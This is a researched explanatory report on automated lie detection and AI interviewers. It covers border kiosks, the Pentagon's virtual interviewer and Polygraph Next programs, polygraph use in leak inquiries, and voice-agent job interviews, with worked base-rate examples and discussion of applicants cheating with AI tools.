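Igor Baikalov, chief scientist at the security firm Securonix, told Verdict that he "wouldn't worry much about false positives" with AVATAR, because it would not replace human guards but let them focus on suspicious people. A false positive harms a traveler much less if an officer can clear it up in two minutes than if it leads to a refusal. But when few travelers lie, officers would still spend most of their time on honest people, and Baikalov's argument does not cover liars who get a green result.

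Because customers define the rules, two airports using the same SensAI software could get very different results. One might send 5% of people to further assessment and the other 30%, so a single accuracy figure from the vendor would not describe how the software performs at either airport.

Logging overrides would help an agency count the false positives that officers recognize, but it would reveal almost nothing about false negatives, because officers do not reassess the travelers whom the software clears. The log could therefore make the system look cautious even if it missed most lies. An agency could reduce this problem by sending a random sample of cleared travelers to the same second interview as flagged travelers, without telling the officer what the software had decided. These extra interviews would take up some of the time that the kiosk saves, and the officer would still need evidence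 beyond the traveler's manner to know who had lied.

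## The Pentagon's virtual interviewer, 2014 to 2026

In 2014 the National Center for Credibility Assessment, the US government's school for polygraph examiners, which also develops new techniques, reported a test of whether people admit more to an on-screen interviewer than on a form. The Pentagon had introduced the term "credibility assessment" in a 2007 directive. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Adds “Credibility Assessment” to Polygraph Program* (2007), the directive defined it as a field that uses bodily reactions and behavior to test "the agreement between an individual's memories and statements". An avatar that only asks questions does no such testing, but Martin, Greff and colleagues (2013) had already worked on combining avatars with bodily measurements in *Integrating physiological measurements with Avatars for effective identification technologies*.

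### 120 trainees and a talking head

Pollina and Barretta (2014), in *The effectiveness of a national security screening interview*, put 120 Army trainees through a mock clearance interview about mental health, alcohol, drugs and crime. The trainees filled in a paper questionnaire before an on-screen avatar interviewed them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Study* (2014). The researchers attached electrodes to record heart and skin activity, then left each trainee alone with the avatar, a talking head, according to Vice's *Robots Are Going to Be Doing National Security Clearance Interviews*. The avatar recognized spoken answers and followed scripted branches, which Engadget's *Government turns to robots for security interviews* compared to a menu.

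The trainees disclosed more alcohol use and more mental health problems to the avatar than they had on the form. Admissions about drugs and criminal charges stayed about the same. SiliconANGLE reports more admissions about drugs, but Vice is probably right because it gives results for each topic. At the end of each part of the interview, the avatar asked whether the trainee wanted to discuss anything, and over 10% added something. If that figure refers to trainees, it was at least 13 people.

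The comparison is hard to interpret because the trainees had already thought about the same topics when they met the avatar. A second copy of the form might also have produced new admissions. The electrodes may have mattered too, since people who think sensors could expose a lie have an extra reason to tell the truth. To separate these causes, the researchers would have needed some trainees to meet the avatar first and others to fill in the form with electrodes attached.

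The published study compared the avatar with the form alone, which is also the wrong comparison if the aim is to save investigators' time, because applicants already go over their forms with a human investigator. The researchers thought that automation could "allow agencies to utilize their human interviewers more effectively", but SiliconANGLE reports that they considered chatbots some way from replacing people. Vice read the same paper as saying that the government could hand these interviews to a computer.

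Almost a quarter of the trainees thought they saw emotion in the avatar's expressionless face, so applicants can experience the same interviewer differently. The researchers hoped that avatars would reduce the gender and cultural bias of human interviewers, but they also recommended avatars with distinctive looks and "culture-specific utterances". As with iBorderCtrl's matched guards, tailoring the avatars this way would give up some of the uniformity that was supposed to reduce the bias.

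### Admissions and detected lies

An interviewer that gets people to disclose facts about themselves differs from a lie detector, which assesses people who have disclosed nothing and can be wrong about any of them. The difference matters most when few people have something to hide.

Suppose 300 of 10,000 applicants have a drinking problem. Of these, 150 admit it on a form and another 50 admit it to an avatar. The remaining 100 deny it, as do the 9,700 applicants without a problem. The agency then checks these 9,800 denials with a lie detector that is 80% accurate.

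| Method | Additional problem drinkers found | Other applicants wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Avatar that elicits admissions | 50 | 0 |
| Lie detector used on the remaining 9,800 | 80 | 1,940 |

The numbers are invented, and real avatars also make mistakes. AVATAR's speech recognition in Nogales sometimes confused "yes" and "no", which could turn a denial into an admission. An investigator can still ask the person about an admission and then check it, whereas a flag shows only that the software classified the denial as suspicious.

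Disclosure is limited by what people choose to reveal. An avatar may persuade an applicant who is embarrassed about drinking to admit it, but it is unlikely to persuade a foreign agent who has rehearsed the answer. An agency that penalizes admissions without catching false denials will penalize the more honest applicants. More admissions would also not prove that a given person had told the whole truth, because the researchers had no complete record of the trainees' lives to check their answers against.

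Cooper, Pollina and colleagues later tested lie detection itself in *Verbal response time and duration indices of deception in humans* (2017). A computer-generated interviewer at a mock security checkpoint questioned participants, some of whom had taken part in a simulated crime. Participants answered "yes" or "no". A logistic model used how long they took to reply and how long each reply lasted, but no differences in wording. The researchers trained the model on 90 people and tested it on 127 others, of whom it classified 75 (59.1%) correctly.

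That test used separate people for training and testing, which makes its result more trustworthy than some of the higher figures elsewhere in this field. The margin of error is about 9 points, so the true accuracy could be from about 50% to 68%. Unaided judges performing at Bond and DePaulo's 54% average would have classified about six fewer people correctly. The virtual interviewer had shown promise at getting people to talk, but this test was much weaker evidence that it could help catch those who lied.

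### Whether people think a human is there

*It's only a computer* (2014), a study of clinical interviews with virtual humans, argued that people might tell a machine more because they would be less afraid of disclosing things to it and would try less hard to make a good impression. The idea dates from the early use of computers for communication.

The argument is plausible in a clinic, where people have a reason to describe their symptoms, but weaker for a clearance interview. The agency that receives the recording may still judge an applicant for heavy drinking, even though the interviewer is an avatar. The Army trainees in the mock interview had no clearance to lose by talking, so the effect could shrink or vanish when a career depends on the answer.

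The same sense that nobody is there could make lies harder to detect. Psychologists at the University of Twente found that avatars helped in interrogations only if the people being questioned believed that a human controlled the avatars (*Interrogation computers work ... if you believe they are human controlled*). One theory is that liars facing a person have to watch for suspicion and manage their own reactions, which puts them under strain. If they think they are facing a script, they may relax, which would weaken the signs that a detector measures.

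These findings suggest that the two uses may need opposite conditions. An agency would want applicants to feel that they were talking to a mere machine if it hoped to encourage admissions, but that a person was watching if it hoped to detect lies. The evidence for both effects is thin, and nobody has shown how the trade-off works in real clearance interviews. Still, an agency cannot assume that an avatar that does well at one task will do well at the other.

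### From a script to a voice agent

The National Center for Credibility Assessment is now part of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets people for security clearances. In 2022 DCSA officials wrote that it was still an open question whether software could conduct an entire security interview, but called the first results of mock questioning "encouraging". They liked that the software allowed longer, more natural conversations. *Cómo los robots de voz de IA amenazan la psiquis*, a 2025 Defense News article about the agency's later work on a voice agent, reports these remarks.

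A DCSA spokesman told the newspaper that the agency had developed the voice agent to reduce interviewers' gender and cultural biases, as the center had hoped to do in 2014. He said the agency would not use such a system until it had sufficiently studied it and its possible harms. Volunteers could raise concerns after each test, and none had said that the interviewer harmed them.

But experiments with one recent prototype excluded volunteers with mental disorders, according to Renée Cummings, a criminal psychologist at the University of Virginia. Real security interviews usually don't exempt such people. The 2014 study counted their disclosures as a success, so the agency has the least evidence about the applicants who may have the most to disclose and to lose. The lack of complaints from screened volunteers doesn't show that an hour of questions about a past breakdown is harmless for someone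 who fears losing their job.

The CIA had tried a crude automated interrogator by the early 1980s. The program looked for links between the behavior of a supposed spy, "Joe Hardesty", and the words in his answers, and identified topics that might upset him. In 1983 the agency joked that Hardesty could always switch the program off. An applicant for a clearance can't stop an interview so freely, because walking out could end the application.

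Bradley Moss, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, told the newspaper that a human would have to watch the avatar and be able to stop the interview. Herb Lin of Stanford University said this safeguard is limited because the person watching may approve of the abuse. A supervisor can catch a malfunction but provides little protection if the institution wants harsh questioning.

### What the slides describe

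The most detailed account of the program comes from DCSA slides that Defense News obtained through an open records request. The slides date from 2021 to 2025 and describe what the agency, the Air Force and university laboratories have done since 2019 under the name Credibility Assessment Modernization. The work included models to estimate people's feelings and models to find "deceptive speech" in what they said or wrote.

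An undated slide describes an early Air Force model trained on text from Twitter and Reddit and on vocabulary databases such as WordNet. Farakh Zaman of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research explained that this training taught the software everyday language and slang. That is a reasonable first step, but it would not teach the software to recognize lies, because nobody knows which of the millions of posts are lies.

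A Pentagon official told Defense News in July 2026 that the models learned mainly from laboratory studies with volunteers. The two accounts are consistent if developers trained a model first on general text and then on statements from people known to be lying or telling the truth, much as Loconte and colleagues did with FLAN-T5. FLAN-T5 failed on unfamiliar topics, and the Pentagon's models could do the same unless the laboratory studies included interviews about foreign contacts, debts and past drug use. Zaman said a prototype would need "further rigorous testing, validation and a clear transition path" before anyone used it.

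A chart from May 2025 shows how the parts might work together in an interview:

1. An applicant sits in front of an avatar on a screen.
2. A camera and a microphone record the answers, and software turns the speech into text.
3. Several language models receive the sound, video and text, and the system estimates the applicant's emotional state.
4. A human investigator watches and types further questions for the avatar to ask.

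This arrangement is less automated than the scripted avatar of 2014, because a person is present throughout and supplies questions. It could be a strong form of case-by-case review, since the investigator hears every answer, including those the software does not flag, and can follow up at once. But it saves little labor unless one investigator can supervise several interviews.

The arrangement could still weaken the investigator's independence. If the system displays its estimates during the interview, the investigator may ask more about topics where it reports fear. Like SensAI Gateway's adaptive questions, these follow-ups could cause some of the anxiety the system measures. An agency could reduce this risk by having the investigator write down an opinion before seeing any score.

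Applicants also need to know that an investigator is listening. If they think the avatar runs by itself, they may disclose things they would not tell an investigator. The agency may lose some of these disclosures, which made the avatar attractive, if it tells them the truth.

### Reading feelings at 75% accuracy

Another slide set a goal of 75% accuracy for software that interprets an interviewee's feelings from language. This is not comparable to the 76% that RAND's best model achieved, which was for detecting lies. The goal is hard to judge without knowing how many feelings the software must choose from. Random guessing would be right half the time with two equally common feelings and one time in six with six.

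Even software that met the goal might be a poor lie detector, because feelings are only loosely related to lying. Suppose 60% of liars feel afraid when asked about drugs, and so do 40% of honest applicants. Software that recognized fear perfectly and flagged everyone who was afraid would be right 60% of the time if half were lying. If it recognized fear, and its absence, correctly 75% of the time, then

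share of liars flagged = 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 55%

share of honest people flagged = 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 45%

and its accuracy would fall to 55%, about the same as an unaided person's. Improving the software's reading of emotion could never take it above 60% in this example. The rest of the error comes from honest people who are afraid and liars who are calm.

Developers would also need to know what each person in the training data felt. They could ask the volunteers, who may not know or may not say, or ask observers, who may misread them. Defense News adds that the Justice Department has warned employers that emotion recognition can discriminate against capable workers with intellectual or developmental disabilities.

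### Polygraph Next

The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes a program called Polygraph+ or Polygraph Next. Digital Trends reports that the program would receive $6.42 million in the first year and about $30.3 million through 2031. Congress had not approved the request when Qubit reported on it in September 2026. In July a Pentagon official used the names Polygraph+ and Credibility Assessment Modernization interchangeably, which suggests that the old program had continued under a new name.

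A conventional polygraph uses sensors on the body to record breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweat. Polygraph Next would take some of these measurements from a distance and use machine learning to produce scores and advice for examiners. Clubic's *Le Pentagone veut moderniser son polygraphe avec l’IA* names two firms that stood out when the Pentagon sought ideas in 2023. Presage Technologies says it can measure pulse and breathing with ordinary cameras, and Altec Research tracks facial temperature and pore activity. The Pentagon has not said exactly which technology it would use.

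Officials expect faster tests and fewer inconsistencies from badly placed sensors. Automated scoring could also remove differences between examiners, who may interpret the same chart in different ways, but it can repeat the same mistake every time. A 2003 review for the National Academies found little good evidence that polygraphs are accurate in security screening, partly because fear or anger can cause the same physical changes as lying. Machine learning may find patterns that examiners miss, but it still has to determine whether a frightened person is lying.

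Combining several measurements might make cheating harder. Clubic describes a known trick in which a person hides a tack in a shoe and steps on it during neutral questions, which raises the normal reactions used for comparison. Software that also measured facial temperature might detect something odd. It might also flag people with an injured foot, so developers would need to test it on them as well as on people using the trick.

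The training data are a harder problem. The program would store results centrally so that researchers could use them to improve the software. According to Qubit, Marion Oswald, a law professor at Northumbria University, told MIT Technology Review that there is no reliable standard to compare results with, because nobody knows whether past polygraph verdicts were right. Software trained on those verdicts would learn to reproduce the examiners' judgments. Training it on confessions would leave out liars who don't confess, as happened with VeriPol.

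DCSA's work on eye movements continued without a clear result. According to Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization*, the center tested EyeDetect, a commercial system that scores pupil size and eye movements while people answer questions on a screen. By 2022 the Defense Intelligence Agency was testing it on its own personnel, with mixed results. The center then commissioned a government-owned scoring algorithm, and Congress added $3 million. Mixed results can justify more research, but the public also needs to know how low accuracy must be to end a program.

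### What the denial leaves out

Defense News asked the Pentagon about critics' objections, and DCSA replied later in 2026 that its "Modernizing Polygraph" effort did not use generative AI, large language models, vocal analysis or facial expression analysis. The statement applied to "active research and development", and the agency said it would keep watching these technologies in case they became useful.

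The table compares this reply, as Defense News reported it, with what the slides, the budget and officials had described.

| Technology | Earlier material | DCSA's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Large language models | Analyze the interview in the May 2025 chart | Not in current work |
| Analysis of voices and faces | Part of earlier work on estimating trustworthiness | Not in current work |
| Smaller models that look for deceptive wording | In development since 2019 | Not addressed |
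| An avatar that asks the questions | Shown in the May 2025 chart | The university that drew the chart is no longer involved |
| Algorithms that score bodily signals | In the 2027 budget request | Not addressed |

DCSA could use a word-count model like RAND's without contradicting its denial, because such a model is neither generative nor a language model, and it analyzes a transcript, not a voice. It could also use a scripted avatar like the one from 2014. There is no evidence that it uses either, but both are obvious things to ask about, and the agency did not address them.

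DCSA also said the Air Force had no part in the active phase, so it is unclear what happened to the models the Air Force trained and whether another office still has them. The agency declined to describe the project's scope or explain why it had left out voices and faces. It may have found that analyzing them did not work. If so, publishing that result would be useful after seven years of research.

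Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents clearance holders, worried that software would give the examiner an opinion, which the denial did not rule out. In a conventional test, he said, the machine records the body's responses and a human examiner forms the opinion. The examiner could still overrule the software, but automation bias might make that less likely. The denial therefore matters less to an applicant than how accurate the new scores are and how often examiners would reject them, both of which remain unknown.

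### The case for speed

Officials have good reason to want faster vetting. At a congressional hearing, the Government Accountability Office testified that a top-secret clearance takes over 200 days, 80% longer than the government's goal, according to EIN Presswire's *Hearing Wrap Up*. That implies a goal of roughly 110 days. During the wait, the agency has an empty post and an honest applicant may take another job.

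The largest improvements that officials describe come from checking records. DCSA now checks databases continuously instead of reinvestigating people every five or ten years. One official said the agency learns of possible problems more than seven years sooner for people with secret clearances, and more than two and a half years sooner for those with top-secret ones. An analyst can learn of a Friday arrest by Monday. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), a DCSA official describes using AI for "little tiny decisions" whose results go to a human.

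Record checks use evidence that people can verify. If a database confuses two people with the same name, the applicant can correct the error with a birth certificate, but no document can refute a score for deceptive wording. The gains from record checks therefore don't support the case for automated lie detection, even when both are part of the same modernization effort.

Interviews are only one cause of delay. The Government Accountability Office's witness also described a vetting computer system that the Pentagon had planned to finish in 2019 and now expects to finish in 2027 or 2028. A virtual interviewer would not speed up the parts of an investigation that depend on that system.

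A stronger argument for avatars is that everyone gets the same questions in the same tone, which does not require a lie score. CBS News' *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say* describes a federal hiring pilot for technology staff in which AI agents ask standard questions and managers review the recordings. David Cattler, who led DCSA until September 2025, described a similar division of work for automated vetting in general. He told Military Times that such tools are there to help human analysts, who assess context and intent (*After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*, 2026).

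### Polygraphs in the hunt for leakers

The Pentagon intends to use Polygraph Next to vet staff and find insider threats. Recent leak inquiries show how broadly the department could interpret the second purpose. Those inquiries used polygraphs, and there is no evidence that they used the avatar or the newer software, but the same department would control all these tools.

*Pentagon may use polygraph tests to investigate leaks involving national security* (Cone, 2025) reports that in March 2025 the defense secretary's chief of staff, Joe Kasper, ordered an investigation of leaks and allowed polygraphs. That spring an adviser to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained to the White House that he and his team might have to take the test, and the White House temporarily stopped the practice, according to the Spokesman-Review's *Pentagon plans widespread random polygraphs, NDAs to stanch leaks*.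 The article also describes a later draft plan for random tests of more than 5,000 headquarters staff.

In August 2026, investigators gave polygraph tests to about 50 members of the Joint Staff after press reports that the war with Iran had depleted American munitions. *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, a Hindustan Times article by a former CIA officer, describes these tests and a wider wave of testing in 2025.

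The American Polygraph Association claims an accuracy of 80% to 94%. The table applies that range to the two groups, using guesses for the numbers of leakers and assuming the range holds equally for leakers and everyone else.

| Group tested | Honest people flagged at 94% | Honest people flagged at 80% | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people, one leaker | 3 | 10 | 8–24% |
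| 5,000 people, ten leakers | 299 | 998 | 1–3% |

The case for testing was stronger in the munitions leak inquiry, which, unlike random testing, concerned one incident and a fairly small group. The JASONs thought polygraphs worked best under those conditions. Even then, most of the people flagged would probably have leaked nothing, and if the leaker was not among the 50, that would be true of everyone flagged.

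An agency can find such a test useful even if its verdicts are inaccurate. The former CIA officer, who took about a dozen polygraphs, writes that the test's power lies in "creating the conditions under which deception is confessed". For example, an examiner may suggest that a chart looks odd, and a nervous applicant may volunteer an old relationship or some drug use from decades ago. These admissions may not be disqualifying, but they can change how the agency sees the applicant. Oswald told MIT Technology Review that the tests serve mainly to intimidate people and extract confessions.

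This also relies on people disclosing information, but it puts more pressure on them. The 2014 avatar asked an open question and waited, although its electrodes may have made people feel some pressure too. An examiner can probably get more disclosures by telling someone that the software has detected a lie, even if the software is wrong. Managers who judge such a system by the number of admissions would have little reason to improve its accuracy. They could even mistake pressured admissions from honest people for evidence that the scores work.

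Some of the people caught may have broken the law, and governments are entitled to protect classified information. A former senior defense official told The Washington Post that "there may be some goodness" in random testing, but thought its real aim was to frighten people who might talk to the press. Zaid asked why the Pentagon needed it now "other than to intimidate the workforce and ensure tighter control". Staff who fear the test may also stop reporting problems through official channels. Just Security's *The Pentagon Wants to Streamline Security Clearances by Using AI* similarly warned that the software in an earlier Pentagon project, which used machine learning on personal data, might flag whistleblowers who had followed the rules.

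### Little to appeal against

Someone wrongly flagged needs to know what the software found and have a chance to answer it, but clearance applicants often get neither. The former CIA officer says agencies have halted clearances after applicants reacted strongly to questions about drugs or foreign contacts, even when nobody documented any disqualifying behavior. If an application merely stalls, the applicant may have no decision to contest.

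Machine learning could make this worse, according to Just Security. Some models offer little insight into how they reach a result, so an agency may be unable to give a reason even if it wants to. It may also refuse, because an explanation that helps an honest applicant could teach a spy how to pass. National security agencies usually put protecting their methods first, and the article concludes that challenging such a system would be "nearly impossible".

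The concern about spies is legitimate, as the tack in the shoe shows, but the agency could keep the details secret and still let cleared outsiders test the software on known liars and known truth-tellers, and publish both error rates. It could also give applicants a transcript of the interview and tell them which topic raised concern. An honest applicant who learned that the problem was a trip in 2019 could produce the receipts, and a foreign agent would learn little from the same information.

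As of 2025, the main federal directives on clearances did not authorize eye-movement scores or other algorithmic lie-detection results as evidence in the final decision, according to Biometric Update. When the publication asked whether that might change, DCSA referred it to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The lack of authorization gives applicants some protection, since an official should not cite a score to deny a clearance. But a score could still prompt a second interview, influence the examiner's questions and lead to an admission, and the final decision would cite only the admission. The applicant could dispute the admission but might never learn that software had prompted the inquiry.

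## Job interviews run by software, and applicants who cheat or abuse it

Employers have tried automated interviewers on far more people than the Pentagon has. From March to June 2025, a recruitment firm in the Philippines used a voice agent, software that holds a spoken conversation, to interview people for customer service jobs. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 67,056 applications: 40,103 to the voice agent, 13,557 to human recruiters, and 13,396 to a group in which applicants could choose between the two.

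The agent introduced itself as an AI and followed the same guide as the recruiters. It asked about topics such as location, shift work, career goals and experience, and its follow-up questions depended on the answers. Applicants then took a test of English and analytical skills. A human recruiter reviewed each completed interview and test and decided whether to make an offer.

| Share of all applications | Human interviewer | Voice agent | Relative increase |
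|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

For every 1,000 applications, the agent led to about ten more job offers, ten more people starting work and eight more still in the job a month later. The groups were large enough that these differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. Of the firm's recruiters, 48% had predicted lower retention after AI interviews, and only 13% had predicted higher.

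Recruiters also gave better scores to the agent's interviews than to their own. After an agent's interview, 68% of offers led to the applicant starting the job, against 65% after a recruiter's. If recruiters had just been more lenient after the agent's interviews, that rate should have been lower, because more offers would have gone to people who never turned up or failed the later checks.

Among people who started the job, 82% were still employed a month later whether AI or a human had interviewed them, so the gain in retention came from more people starting. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes a 6% retention advantage among applicants who accepted an offer and started, but the paper's figure covers everyone who accepted. The 2026 version of Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* adds that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

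The researchers think the agent collected more useful information. It covered 6.8 topics per interview on average, while recruiters covered 5.5. Part of that gap exists because recruiters cut short about 25% of their interviews when an applicant failed to meet a requirement, such as living close enough, while the agent cut short about 7%. Stopping early in such a case is sensible. The 2026 version puts more weight on consistency, because the agent's interviews varied less than those of the 131 recruiters, who each have their own habits.

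### What the voice agent did not test

This is strong evidence that software can ask the questions in a routine job interview without making hiring worse. It doesn't show whether software can detect lies, because the agent produced no deception score and nobody recorded which applicants had lied.

Starting a job and staying for a month are poor substitutes for such a record. An applicant who invents a year at another call center may still be happy to stay. The client companies ran checks between offer and start, which may have caught some false claims, but some people also failed to start because they changed their minds.

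The experiment was also limited to one provider, one labor market and one family of jobs, as *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, points out. Jabarian told Chicago Booth that voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best. After the study he took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm, which had supplied the data but had no part in the analysis.

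Of the applicants who were offered a choice and made one, 78% chose the agent over a human interviewer. Convenience probably mattered a lot, because the agent was available at any hour. Those who chose it scored slightly lower on both tests, averaging 3.14 out of 6 in English against 3.37 for those who chose a human. The scores don't show that these applicants meant to deceive the agent, or even that they expected an easier interview, though some may have.

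Human review slowed hiring. Among remote applicants who eventually started work, the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days after an AI agent's interview and 2.6 days after a recruiter's, because recruiters took longer to review interviews they had not conducted. The agent's faster scheduling did not make up for this delay. Using the agent might not have saved money either. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview cost about $2.48 at local wages and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.03, depending on the vendor's price.

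Recruiters also trusted the agent's interviews less. Among walk-in applicants, an interview score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by 10 percentage points if the recruiter had done the interview, and by about 7 if the agent had. Recruiters relied more on the language test when the agent had done the interview. The agent gave them a recording and a transcript but no verdict to accept or reject, so this apparent opposite of automation bias may not hold when software does give a verdict.

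### Forty-eight words

The voice agent got people to talk at length, but a chatbot that makes them type may get shorter answers. In *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Sylvara, Wang and colleagues analyzed chatbot interviews with 130 students and 88 working adults. The chatbot asked 15 questions about how participants had behaved at work, and they typed an average of 48 words per question. In an earlier Swiss study, 203 people who answered such questions aloud to two human interviewers averaged 166 words.

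The two groups differed in more than the interviewer. The Swiss participants were practicing for real applications and got detailed feedback, while the chatbot's participants took part for course credit or pay. Speech also contains filler that people don't type, but the Swiss interviewers asked for brief answers, so the gap might otherwise have been wider. Typing seems a more likely cause than the absence of a human, because the voice agent's applicants had more exchanges with it than others had with recruiters, though the study can't be used to confirm this.

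Word-based scoring works badly on short answers because each word counts for more. The toy word score from the start of this reference gave "afraid" a weight of 0.8 for each occurrence per hundred words. Suppose the rest of an answer scores 0.5, and the applicant adds one "afraid".

| Length of answer | "Afraid" per hundred words | Added to z | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 words | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.84 |
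| 166 words | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.62 |

One word moves the short answer's score past even a threshold of 0.8 but barely changes the long answer's score. An honest person's word rates also vary more between short answers than between long ones. If someone says "I" six times per hundred words on average, and the occurrences are independent, that rate would typically vary by about 3.5 either way in a 48-word answer and by about 1.9 in a 166-word one.

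Combining all 15 answers gives the software about 720 typed words and a steadier result. But like RAND's models, it then can't identify which answer contains the lie.

Sylvara and colleagues used a language model, Llama 3.1, to score personality from typed answers. Its scores agreed well with those of human raters who read the same answers, with average correlations of 0.68 for students and 0.73 for working adults. Yet the human ratings of conscientiousness had practically no relation to how the working adults described themselves. People aren't always right about themselves, but these results should warn anyone scoring honesty that a model can agree with human readers because both make the same guesses from too little text.

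The chatbot only repeated its question if someone asked for clarification. The researchers suggest adding follow-up prompts when an answer is short, which would produce longer answers but make the interviews somewhat less standardized.

### A prototype that looked for lies

Twyman, Pentland and Spitzley (2018), in *Deception Detection in Online Automated Job Interviews*, did try to add lie detection to a job interview. Their design worked in this order:

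1. The employer decides what to measure, such as competence, social skills or truthfulness, and the system selects a set of fixed questions for it.
2. The applicant records video answers.
3. Software extracts raw behavioral data from the videos.
4. It refines the data into indicators of whatever the employer wanted to measure.

They built a prototype and tested it in an experiment with a job interview scenario. They called the paper research in progress and the results evidence of "the potential of the concept", which justifies a larger study but not rejecting an applicant.

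In *Design Principles for Signal Detection in Modern Job Application Systems*, the same three researchers (Twyman, Pentland and Spitzley, 2020) argue that applicants so often manipulate the signals employers rely on that those signals become unreliable. They propose a class of systems, called SIGHT, to identify fabricated qualifications. These are a better target than deceptiveness in general because a university can confirm or deny a degree. They also set a tougher test for the software, which would have to provide something that a phone call to the university does not.

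The later paper *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (2026) describes neural networks that track facial expressions and head movements over time, rather than words, in recordings of real job candidates. According to the title, they recognize selling and lying "much more correctly" than human interviewers. The models estimate how much a candidate engaged in honest and deceptive self-presentation, which is more realistic than labeling a whole interview true or false.

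The candidates supplied the labels themselves, because only they know how much they faked. But a candidate who lies to an employer may also lie on a researcher's questionnaire, so these labels have much the same weakness as the confessions behind VeriPol.

### Exaggerating for a machine

Researchers call an applicant's efforts to look good "impression management". It can be honest, such as choosing your best true story, or deceptive, such as claiming to have led a project you only worked on, which is a lie by Vrij's definition.

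Much of the research concerns asynchronous interviews, in which applicants answer questions on an online platform without a live interviewer. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes these as replacing face-to-face interviews. *Comparing job applicant deception in asynchronous vs synchronous video interviews* looked at deceptive impression management in recorded and live video interviews, with and without AI assessment. Applicants have generally deceived less in recorded interviews than in live ones, and both AI and human raters have had trouble spotting the deception.

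So the absence of an interviewer doesn't necessarily make people less honest, but knowing that an AI will judge them might. *From Opacity to Transparency*, by Akshat Lakhiwal and three colleagues, compared online job seekers who expected different evaluators. According to the paper's appendix, one group learned that a human would evaluate their recorded answers, and another that an AI would. A third group learned that an AI would evaluate them and also what it would assess, how and why. The job was a managerial position in the person's own field.

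People who expected an AI and received no explanation reported considerably more exaggeration and "deceptive embellishments" than those who expected a human, according to *Interviewing with AI?*, a University of Georgia news release. The researchers' analysis of the videos matched these reports. Participants said they had to embellish because they couldn't predict how the system would judge them.

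In the study, applicants who exaggerated their qualifications scored as well with the AI evaluator as those who sincerely claimed the same qualifications. Human evaluators generally marked the exaggerators down and gave their best ratings to people who seemed authentic.

The human evaluators did better here than Bond and DePaulo's 54% would suggest. They may have been reacting to the applicants' manner. "Throwing the kitchen sink" at a question, as Lakhiwal put it, can sound false even when every item is true, and an honest but nervous applicant might do it too. Rating people lower for seeming inauthentic is also easier than working out which of their claims is false.

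Whether such human judgment helps depends on which applicants the reviewers see. In the earlier examples of flag-only review, the software sent the suspicious cases to a person. Employers that use AI to rank applicants usually want to see the best ones instead. Their managers may notice that some of the top candidates exaggerated, but they never meet the honest applicants those candidates pushed down the list.

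These findings also don't fully apply to the Philippine experiment, where the voice agent told applicants that a human would evaluate them, so they had less reason to guess at a machine's preferences. *Revealing the influence of AI and its interfaces*, a field study of real applicants, compared three AI interview interfaces and found that they could raise or lower both honest and deceptive impression management, so AI's effect on lying depends partly on the system's design.

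### Answers from somebody else

Applicants can now get help from AI during an interview. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with security clearances, lists several ways they cheat with it. Some candidates put the interviewer's questions to a chatbot and read the replies from a second monitor. Others use products that display suggested answers in real time. One vendor, Final Round AI, advertises its Interview Copilot as an "all-in-one AI interview helper". The advertising shows that the company sees a market for such help, but not how many people use it.

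Some applicants have a stand-in take the interview for them. In the most elaborate version, software puts the applicant's face over the stand-in's on video, or disguises the stand-in's voice. A ClearanceJobs article describes face-swapping as something people could do, but its writer had never come across a case. There seems to be no reliable published figure for how often applicants use AI-fed answers or stand-ins in automated interviews. Vendors of detection software have an incentive to make the problem sound large, so employers should ask how they counted cases.

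*Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (2026) cites a survey of 32 professionals who recruit software engineers. Most of their organizations had not changed how they evaluate candidates in response to AI coding tools, and the recruiters reported that skill had become harder to judge. The survey is too small to establish how common cheating is, and the paper warns against concluding that remote interviews provide no useful information.

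Lie detectors were not built to catch candidates who read out answers supplied by AI. If a candidate reads out a chatbot's correct explanation of a database error, every sentence is true, but the candidate is deceiving the interviewer about who worked it out. A word-count model that scores the answer would in effect be scoring the chatbot's writing.

Stand-ins are an even worse problem for software that compares people with their own baseline, as AVATAR did. The baseline would be the stand-in's, and the stand-in might be relaxed. Someone reading another person's work history, with no claim to defend, may also sound less like a liar than the real applicant would.

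Cheating could also sway human reviewers. In the Philippine experiment, recruiters were more likely to make offers to applicants with a richer vocabulary and more complex sentences, at least in interviews they had conducted themselves. Applicants can get both from an AI helper. Jabarian and Henkel noted that a voice agent has to withstand applicants who parrot buzzwords or read from a script.

### Honest people with polished answers

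Many honest applicants use AI to tidy their writing, especially when they apply in a second language. This changes the words that a word-count model relies on.

An applicant might write, "I got the order wrong, but I called the customer and I fixed it." A chatbot might turn this into "Recognizing the error, I promptly contacted the customer and resolved the issue." The second version tells the same story with one "I" instead of three and no "but".

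In the toy model, statement A used "I" six times and "but" twice per hundred words, and scored 0.12. Suppose polishing cuts these to two and none and leaves "afraid" and "go" alone. Then

z = 0.4 − 0.3 × 2 − 0.5 × 0 + 0.8 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.2

and the score rises to 0.55. At a threshold of 0.5, the software now flags an honest person for using a writing aid.

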